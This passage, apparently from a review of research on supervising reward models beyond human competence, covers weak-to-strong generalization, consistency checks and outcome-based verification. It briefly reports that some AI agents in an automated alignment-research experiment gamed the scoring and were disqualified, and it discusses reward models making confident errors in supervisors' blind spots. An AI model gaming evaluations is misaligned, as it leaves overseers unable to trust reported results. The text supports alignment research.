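In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five levels. Most were process reward models, which score each step of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. The solution to a hard problem may consist largely of steps that also occur in solutions to easy ones.

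A 34-billion-parameter language model scored 52.5% on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, using a reward model to help choose among 1,024 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% after reinforcement learning, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all difficulty levels. These 2024 figures are for small models, and current systems score far higher.

Both scores include the easy problems, which make up nearly half the test. The smaller model's results are less impressive on the hard problems alone. The researchers first trained it on worked solutions to easy problems, then tried three reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO and iterative DPO did best.

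| Further training of the 7B model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO, easy problems, final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO, all problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO, easy problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO, all problems, with reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Iterative DPO reached 16.0% accuracy on hard problems without training on any of them. The test has about 260 hard problems, so going from 14.9% to 16.0% means solving about three more. Training on hard problems, with only the reward model judging the answers, lowered accuracy on them below its starting point.

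The reward models helped more when they chose among finished answers. Sun and colleagues found that weighting votes by reward score beat a plain majority vote, and by a wider margin on hard problems. They also trained a reward model on introductory programming exercises from APPS and tested it on harder ones. On interview-level problems, 3.3% of the programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model passed every test. When the reward model picked the best of 16 programs, 10.7% of its picks passed. On 100 competition-level problems, the number solved rose from none to three. The reward model could recognise some correct programs for problems harder than any in its training, though most of its picks were wrong.

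### Wrong labels, hard problems

Real raters keep labelling when cases exceed their competence, so ordinary preference data also contains wrong labels on hard cases. Burns and colleagues studied this by putting a small language model in the raters' place. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the same large model on true labels to find out how well it could do with full supervision.

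Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the fully supervised model that the weakly supervised model makes up:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result with weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{result with true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a model trained with full supervision is right 90% of the time, and a model trained on the weak labels is right 75% of the time, then the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A model that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

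A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate model. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer ones. One reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels, for a PGR of 0.58. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its PGR was only 0.42 because it reached 74.9% with true labels. A model with a PGR of 1 does as well as it would have with true labels, but it may still make many mistakes.

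Their main experiments used models related to GPT-4, with the largest having about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

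The larger models nearly always did better than their supervisors, although the researchers trained them only to match the supervisors' labels. On the language tasks, the larger models did better still when the researchers also trained them to be confident in their own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Passing the supervision through models of intermediate size helped on chess but not in reward modelling.

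### Why reward modelling did worse

Burns and colleagues list this as an open question, but some of their experiments offer clues. One possible cause of failure is that the reward models copied their supervisor's mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if they repeated some of its errors. When the reward model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05.

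But the models for the language tasks also copied mistakes, and there the best stopping point would have added about 0.15. By this measure, copying did less damage to the reward models, so it doesn't explain why they did worse. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reward models went through their data once and the others twice.)

A better candidate is salience, the researchers' term for how readily a little training can bring out a concept the model already has. The largest models could do many of the language tasks from a short instruction and a few examples, which suggests that those concepts were already salient. To make the reward modelling task more salient, the researchers first trained the large model to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Adding this step and stopping training at the best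 moment brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, which is competitive with the other tasks.

That result has two weaknesses. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may have contained information that a weak supervisor couldn't have supplied. Finding the best moment to stop also requires true labels, so developers without them couldn't do it.

The "true" labels in this experiment were also the choices of human raters. A PGR of 1 would mean that the large model predicts those choices, mistakes included, as well as if it had trained on them directly. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model can learn what people prefer from a weak model's flawed labels, but not whether it can learn R* from flawed human labels.

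### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

Average accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter most for a reward model, which are confident ones in places where the supervisor has no clear opinion. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure these directly. For each pair of answers, they turn a model's preference into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the right answer is better. Write C_s for the strong model's confidence, C_w for the weak model's and τ for a margin. The measure is the share of the strong model's errors for which

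$$C_s < 0.5 - \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |C_w - 0.5| < \tau$$

With τ at 0.2, for example, this counts errors where the strong model gives the right answer less than a 30% chance and the weak model gives it between 30% and 70%. The researchers call this "blind-spot deception", but the definition requires only a confident error, not an intention to deceive. The measure is also a share of errors, so a model could score worse after correcting most of its other errors.

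The researchers compared four ways of training the weak and strong models on two sets of human preference data. Of the quantities they examined, the strong model's variance was most strongly associated with these errors. This variance is roughly how much the model's estimates vary between different answers to the same request. They propose it as an early warning. Developers can compute it without true labels, but the researchers needed human labels to find that it was associated with errors.

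Osooli and colleagues also prove a limit on the strong model's error. If E_w is the weak model's average squared error in estimating the true reward, and D is the average squared difference between the two models' estimates, then the strong model's error E_s satisfies

$$E_s \le \left(\sqrt{E_w} + \sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

The same reasoning gives a lower limit, with a minus sign in place of the plus. If E_w is 0.09 and D is 0.04, the strong model's error could be anything from 0.01 to 0.25. The size of the disagreement doesn't show whether the strong model moved towards the truth or away from it. Developers can measure D without labels, but they need labels to measure E_w. The result also applies only to outputs that the weak model tends to produce, while a reward model in use has to score the outputs of a stronger model.

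### Asking less of the supervisor

A weak supervisor may be able to help without labelling anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer and the strong model revises it. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the weak model alone scored 40.0%. The strong model scored 71.7% alone and 75.0% with the weak model's criticism, a gain of two problems. With criticism, its score also rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

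Some of the IFEval gain probably comes from having a second try. Jin and colleagues also reused criticisms that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Over 16 attempts, the strong model got at least one right answer on 77.8% of IFEval tasks without criticism, 90.8% with ordinary criticism and 88.0% with these harmful criticisms. On GPQA, there was no gain with the harmful criticisms. When the researchers later trained the strong model with criticisms, they kept only those that had led to a correct revision, which required knowing the correct answers.

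Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, try to separate what a weak model has learned from its limitations. They compare the weak model before and after reinforcement learning. If π₀(y) and π₁(y) are the probabilities that it gives answer y before and after, the strong model's reward for y is

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_1(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$$

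An answer whose probability under the weak model rises from 1% to 4% earns a reward, Δ, of about 1.4, the natural log of the ratio. One that falls from 20% to 10% earns about −0.7, even though the weak model still gives it the higher probability. In one test, a student that scored 56.7% on AIME dropped to about 50% when it imitated a teacher that scored 51.3%, but rose to 63.1% when trained with Δ as its reward. This suggests that a strong model can learn from a weaker one without being limited to its level. But the teacher's own reinforcement learning had relied on problems with checkable answers, so the method still needs a reliable signal to pass on.

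### Automated researchers and a near-perfect score

AI agents working largely by themselves achieved the highest PGR for preference data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong model had four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

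In the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the agents couldn't see the true labels, but could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that had the labels and returned the PGR. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

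Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer there. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the most effective one, but according to the technical report its PGR in the original experiment was 0.78. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's preferences properly, and they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

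### Every score needed the answers

All these researchers had true labels for the hard cases, or human preferences standing in for them. They needed these to compute their results, and often used them earlier. Sun and colleagues kept the version of each model that was most accurate on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so labels on hard problems influenced a method meant to work without them. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against the true labels during development, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

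An experiment needs true labels to show whether a method works, but this limits what developers can conclude from the results about outputs that nobody can judge. To compute a PGR, developers need the accuracy of the supervisor, the weakly supervised model and the fully supervised model. On outputs that nobody can judge, they can't measure these accuracies, only how often the reward model agrees with its supervisor.

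In the earlier example, the supervisor was right 60% of the time and full supervision gave 90% accuracy. Suppose a developer somehow knew both figures and found that the weakly supervised model agreed with its supervisor on 85% of two-way choices. By the earlier formula for agreement with raters, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so its PGR could be from −0.5 to 0.5.

In published tests, reward models trained on easy cases scored well on some hard cases that people could check. They may do equally well on hard cases that people can't check, but this prediction is less reliable the less those cases resemble the ones tested.

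### What makes the forecast better or worse

A model's performance on hard cases may depend on how much harder they are than the cases it was trained on. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings. Models trained on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1,200 often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Someone who could check only puzzles rated up to 1,500 would have seen steady improvement and might have expected it to continue on harder ones.

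These models chose moves rather than scoring them, but developers can run the same kind of test on a reward model. They can train it on levels 1 and 2 and test it on level 3, then train it on levels 1 to 3 and test it on level 4, and so on up to the hardest level that experts can label. Accuracy at the next level would be easier to predict if it declined gradually than if it dropped suddenly, though the chess results show that accuracy can drop with little warning after staying high. The levels also reflect what people find hard, and a problem that people find only slightly harder may be much less familiar to the model.

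A large model is less likely to outperform its weak supervisor if the supervisor's errors are easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a remark to each question saying whether the weak model thought the answer was correct. The large model could then match the labels by repeating the remark. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the added training in confidence it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. When the researchers instead made the wrong labels random, the large model learned to ignore many of them and became much more accurate than its labels.

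In the ordinary experiments, larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This may not carry over to human raters, because language models learn from human writing and get better at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, and also because the models could have picked up some knowledge from their training text, such as answers to simple science questions. The image classifiers are some evidence against the second worry, since they had never seen a classification label before AlexNet supervised them, but they were recognising objects that people can also recognise.

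Optimising against a reward model adds another source of uncertainty. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but never trained a language model against them. Sun and colleagues did, with the mixed results described above. They also found that picking the highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting, and suspected that this kind of selection exploited the reward model's errors. Tests meant to predict how a reward model will perform in use should therefore include using it to select outputs or to train the model that produces them.

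## What can consistency checks reveal when nobody knows the right answer?

Developers can find some of a reward model's mistakes without knowing the right score for any output. They give the model several inputs whose right scores must be related in a known way, then look for scores that break that relationship. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and have long used it on programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

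### When two answers can't both be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. Write f for the model and x₁, …, xₙ for its inputs. P is a relation between the inputs that people can verify. Q is a relation that must hold between the right answers whenever P holds between the inputs. The model is consistent if, for all inputs,

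$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

If P holds but the model's answers break Q, at least one of those answers is wrong, though the check can't show which.

Suppose a forecasting model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. This fails a consistency check, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If the right probability of the event is p%, the two forecasts are off by |70 − p| and |p − 50| points. Whatever p is, these errors add up to at least 20 points, so at least one forecast is off by 10 or more. The total could be much larger, such as 25 + 45 = 70 points if p is 95. But forecasts of 70% and 30% would pass the check even if the event were almost impossible.

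### Checking a chess engine that no one can beat

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, so people can't say what score the engine should give a difficult position. It scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, assuming best play from both sides. The rules of chess guarantee that certain positions have the same value. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the value. Giving each player the other's set-up doesn't change it either. When a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after that move. Playing the engine's own recommended move should also leave the score almost unchanged.

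Fluri and colleagues measured how often Leela's scores differed between such positions.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players' set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

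Large differences were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black. It estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and 0% after. A beginner who couldn't judge either position could still see that one of these numbers was badly wrong.

Leela looks ahead through a set number of positions before it gives a score. Increasing that number eightfold, to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search that repeatedly altered positions to make the differences larger found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2 to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% under random sampling, although differences above 0.05 became less common. Training a language model against a reward model involves a similar search, so the reward model's low failure rate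 on ordinary outputs may not last.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

The same study tested language models on forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs. GPT-4 did much worse with Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of A given B times the probability of B to equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A. It strongly violated this rule in 58.8% of cases, by the study's measure.

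They then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on negation fell to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is about five of 104 questions and could be chance, but the new prompt didn't fix the other kinds of inconsistency.

It is often unclear who should get bail, but a worse criminal record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions with more or fewer crimes, or more or less serious ones. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

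### Does consistency predict accuracy?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared the consistency of forecasts with their accuracy, using questions about events whose outcomes had since become known. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. It measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a set of related forecasts.

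How well inconsistency predicted inaccuracy depended heavily on the check. One check required the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both. Violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models that were more consistent about negation tended to be slightly less accurate. Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49.

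A forecaster that always answered 50% would pass seven of the ten checks while knowing nothing about the future. On the news questions, the three checks it would fail correlated most strongly with accuracy. This suggests choosing checks that an uninformed model can't pass.

Consistency did not seem to cause the accuracy. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one or two checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. Part of the correlation probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The researchers also tested few models and left out any that forecast worse than random guessing.

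### Checks that a reward model can fail

Some familiar consistency checks are useless for a reward model that gives each output a single score. One is the check for transitivity. A judge that compares outputs two at a time can fail it by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that gives single scores always passes, even if the scores are random, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's.

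More useful checks compare the reward model's scores for an output and an altered version of it. In an invariance check, the change shouldn't affect quality, so the score should stay the same. In a direction check, the change can only make the output worse, so the score must not rise.

A proof that no available expert can judge might begin with two lemmas, smaller results that the main argument uses. If neither lemma relies on the other, swapping them can't affect whether the proof is valid. A person can check that without understanding either lemma. Renaming a variable throughout also doesn't affect validity, provided the new name isn't already in use.

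Suppose the reward model gives the original proof 2.0 and the reordered one 0.5. Under the formula that links scores to preferences,

$$P(\text{original preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.0-0.5)}} \approx 0.82$$

If validity is what matters, the two versions are equally good and the right figure is 50%, so the score difference of 1.5 is a mistake whether or not the proof is valid. It could also change which answer a user gets, because a different, flawed proof with a score of 1.2 would lose to the original version but beat the reordered one.

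To check whether a reward model's score moves in the right direction, someone could reverse an inequality in a line of a proof that they can verify on its own. The score should not rise, but it need not fall, because the proof may already have been invalid for another reason. In rare cases a rise is justified, such as when the new mistake cancels an old one.

Developers also have to decide what the score should measure. If they value clarity as well as validity, a proof with awkwardly ordered lemmas may deserve a slightly lower score.

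### How reward models do under harmless changes

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of style by altering both answers in a pair and testing whether the reward model still preferred the same one. For example, it shortened the variable names in two Python programs and removed unnecessary spaces, which makes both programs harder to read but shouldn't change which is better. It applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

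In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every right answer put its final result in a box, while every wrong answer put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score came from recognising the format. Of the seven reward models that give single scores, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes tested. Developers who chose a reward model by its benchmark score might have chosen the wrong one.

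*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five process reward models changed their scores when step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems were altered. It altered 4,687 solutions in three ways: adding steps that restated earlier ones, reordering steps that didn't depend on each other, and inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". After reordering, Math-Shepherd scored 32.8% of the solutions more than a tenth higher than before. Adding restated steps raised 47.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores by more than a tenth.

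Averaging can explain why padding works. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, and its four steps average 0.6, adding two easy restatements that each score 0.9 raises its score to 0.7 without contributing anything new.

The study also found that supposedly harmless changes can make a solution invalid. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, mostly because the software had missed a dependency between steps. In such cases P doesn't hold, and a changed score isn't evidence of a mistake. The researchers removed the changes that the annotators rejected, but the annotators saw only a sample, so other invalid changes may remain. Such errors would be harder for people to spot in a research-level proof.

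A reward model can pass the invariance checks and still miss mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), rephrasing a solution or changing its length rarely changed the scores of two process reward models by as much as 0.1. The researchers then paired solutions with unrelated questions. The Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model's scores fell sharply for some solutions and barely changed for many others.

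The two studies seem to disagree about how the Qwen model responds to extra text, possibly because Tiwari and colleagues scored each whole solution by its lowest step score. Extra steps can easily raise an average but rarely raise a minimum. A reward model's consistency can therefore depend on how developers combine its scores.

Pairing an answer with the wrong question is a promising way to test a reward model on outputs that nobody can judge. A proof of one theorem is almost certainly not a proof of an unrelated one, however hard both are, so testers know the mismatched answer is bad. But the mismatch is an obvious flaw, and a reward model that notices it may still miss a subtle one.

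### The part of the error that consistency can't measure

Consistency checks measure how much a model's errors vary between equivalent inputs. Write y for the right score, r₁, …, r_K for the scores that a reward model gives K equivalent versions of an input, and r̄ for their average. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k-y)^2 = (\bar r-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2$$

The left-hand side is the average squared error. The last term is the spread between versions, which anyone can calculate without knowing the right score, y. The remaining term is the error that all versions share, and calculating it requires y.

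Suppose an output deserves 5 out of 5, and a reward model gives four equivalent versions of it scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average squared error is 8, and half of that comes from the spread of the scores. If the model instead gives all four versions a 1, the scores are perfectly consistent, but the average squared error doubles to 16.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, found both inconsistent and inaccurate scores from models that watch a robot and rate its progress from 1 to 5. They kept the robot's behaviour the same and reworded its instructions, using 21,673 paraphrases for 2,390 recorded attempts. They counted a contradiction when the same attempt got 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. When they replaced words with synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory scores on only 5.1% of attempts, but its scores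 were off by 1.0 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash gave contradictory scores on 27.1% of attempts, but its scores were off by only 0.68 points on average.

Contradictions were still a useful warning sign. The researchers had 11 models each choose the best of 20 attempts at a task, and models with more contradictions generally made worse choices. The correlation between the contradiction rate and how far the chosen attempt fell short of the best one was 0.88. As with the forecasters, finding this relationship required the right scores, and it may not hold for tasks where nobody has them.

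A reward model that gives every output the same score would pass every invariance check. It would also pass every direction check, because inserting an error would never raise its score. Evaluators can easily rule out such a model by including some pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

A reward model that imitates its raters is much harder to rule out. Raters who never studied analysis would approve the earlier proof that replaced the limit of some areas with the area under the limit, so the reward model gives it a high score. They would also approve it with its variables renamed or its lemmas reordered, and the score would stay high. Inserting a mistake that the raters could see would lower the score, as it should, while inserting one they couldn't see would leave it unchanged, which the direction check allows. The reward model would pass all these checks and still give a flawed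 proof a high score.

Testers could use a stricter check that requires the reward model's score to fall when someone inserts a mistake into a proof. This works if the original proof was valid, but someone has to know that it was.

Human judgements can be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other logically, but only 60% were right.

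A reward model that has learned raters' preference for length or a confident tone will probably fail checks that alter these features. Consistency checks can therefore expose systematic errors caused by features people know are irrelevant, but not errors caused by missing knowledge if the gap affects every version of the output in the same way.

### Training on a check

Once developers know that a reward model fails a check, they can train it to pass. Wu and colleagues did this by giving it paraphrases of the answers in its training data. If s is the human score for answer y to request x, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, training minimises the average of

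$$(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$$

The second part penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions, and α sets the size of the penalty. This part doesn't reward correct scores, and giving every output the same score would reduce it to zero.

The training also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. On a set of difficult conversations, harmless changes reduced accuracy by 16.6 points for a normally trained reward model, but by only 8.7 points for the model given this training. However, more than half of that difference came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The new reward model still had some practical benefit, as a language model acting as judge preferred the outputs chosen with it in up to 59% of comparisons.

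Jeung and colleagues used a similar penalty and cut contradictions under the most extensive rewording from 20.0% to 5.7%. Average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37 points, but the training also used the correct scores, which probably account for most of the gain in accuracy. Another reward model of the same size, trained by other researchers on labelled robot data, had an average error of 0.46 points.

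After such training, passing a paraphrase check is weaker evidence that the model has learned what matters, because developers have optimised for that result. The evidence can also weaken, more slowly, when researchers use a public set of checks to compare methods. Three months after *reWordBench* appeared, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used it to compare a new training method with older ones.

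Developers can keep some kinds of change out of training and use them only for the final test, and they can keep writing new checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a second model to find checks that the first is likely to fail. *SANE* (2026) automates the writing of invariance and direction checks for a particular judge model, so testers don't have to rely on a fixed list.

### Labels that come from consistency alone

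Consistency can also replace human labels in training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with a pretrained language model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "answer A is more helpful than answer B". Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of true-or-false labels D that gets the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by summing the log probabilities it assigns to them. (This P is unrelated to the relation P above.) I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

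The search usually begins with eight randomly labeled claims. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled claims, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if U rises, and sometimes even if U falls, to avoid getting stuck early.

Predictability alone isn't enough, because labelling every claim "true" makes each label easy to predict. When the search was run on comparisons of helpfulness without the rule against contradictions, it almost always ended with every claim labelled "true".

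The method was often about as accurate as training on correct labels. It scored 77.0% against 78.1% on checking mathematics solutions, and 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions. It also identified which blog post a man had written about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. This result matters most for outputs beyond raters' competence, because it shows that consistency can draw out a skill the raters lack. The researchers could measure that skill only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

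They also trained a reward model for Claude Sonnet 4 on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did about as well as one whose reward model had learned from human labels, though it did better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another of Anthropic's reward models judged the answers, so the experiment can't show that they were good by a standard beyond that model's competence.

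*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods can work because they favour labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model. If the model already has a clear concept of mathematical correctness, labels that follow it will have short descriptions.

The easiest concept to describe may not be the one developers want. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one mentioning the sun always counted as better. Their method did no better than random guessing, because the model could not have inferred this preference from the poems or the instructions.

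More worryingly, the method can settle on a different concept that fits the data equally well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models political statements and asked whether they were factually correct. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, the mathematics problems included a remark by a character agreeing with a randomly chosen solution, which made the methods worse at picking the right one.

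None of the methods tested worked reliably, including probes that search a model's internal activity for consistent beliefs and a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. Combining several methods, or adding correct labels on easy questions, helped only partly. Some methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, which developers might not notice if they couldn't judge the examples.

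Canavan and colleagues include human beliefs among the concepts that may be more prominent than truth in a language model. In a reward model, that concept would probably be human approval. Labels based on which proofs people would accept could be just as consistent and predictable as labels based on which proofs are valid.

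## Can later outcomes settle what evaluators could not judge at the time?

Finding a blind spot that raters and a reward model share requires information that neither had, and sometimes that information becomes available later. Specialists may disagree in January about which of two drought forecasts is better, but by December anyone can compare the forecasts with measured rainfall. In outcome verification, developers store a reward model's scores, wait until people have used the outputs or the facts are known, and test whether higher-scoring outputs led to better results.

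### Storing the scores and waiting

Suppose developers want to test a reward model that ranks repairs to a large program. Before collecting any results, they write down what will count as a good repair, when they will check, and how they will treat repairs with no result. They might count a repair as good if nobody has to undo or correct it within 90 days. If they chose the measure after seeing the results, they could easily find one on which the reward model did well by chance. With twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a spurious success, the chance of at least one such success is 64%.

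Testing many models against one measure has the same effect. ForecastBench, a continually updated test of forecasting, scores several AI systems every two weeks. A forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns that one of them will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake, but the statistical point is sound. Developers should therefore report how many reward models they tried, along with the best result. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) reports that its researchers didn't look at their test results until the very end.

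Next, the developers store each repair, its score, the raters' verdict and the exact version of the reward model. They put the repairs into use, and someone who hasn't seen the scores later records what happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) enforces this separation when training a forecasting model. The forecaster is given only news from before a cutoff date, and a second language model uses later news to determine whether the event happened. The second model isn't given the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but can't systematically favour the forecaster.

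As in an audit by held-out experts, the most informative cases are those where the reward model and the raters disagreed. Suppose the two ranked different repairs first for 80 bugs, and the developers try both repairs for each bug on separate groups of machines. If the reward model's choice holds up better for 52 bugs (65%), the 95% confidence interval is about 55 to 75%, which is entirely above the 50% expected by chance.

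### Forecasting questions

Later outcomes settle forecasts most quickly and clearly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an AI agent on its forecasts every day. At 8 p.m. the system collects 500 questions due to be answered the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The agent searches the web and gives each event a probability, which the system stores. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the agent. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of this training.

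Most researchers use events that have already happened, because waiting for future ones would take weeks or more, as *OpenForecaster* explains. This works if the model's training text ends before the events and nothing it reads reveals the results. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, if a researcher collecting finished questions in June finds one that asks whether something will happen by December, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a "no" would have had to wait until December. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested only on questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. They also used another AI model to find news stories with the wrong date.

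Several groups have used such questions to train models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the outcome. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also had the model forecast each event on several dates, so they could score several forecasts against one outcome. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Test questions | Equal odds for every outcome | Before training | After training |
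|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), Polymarket | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), Metaculus | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

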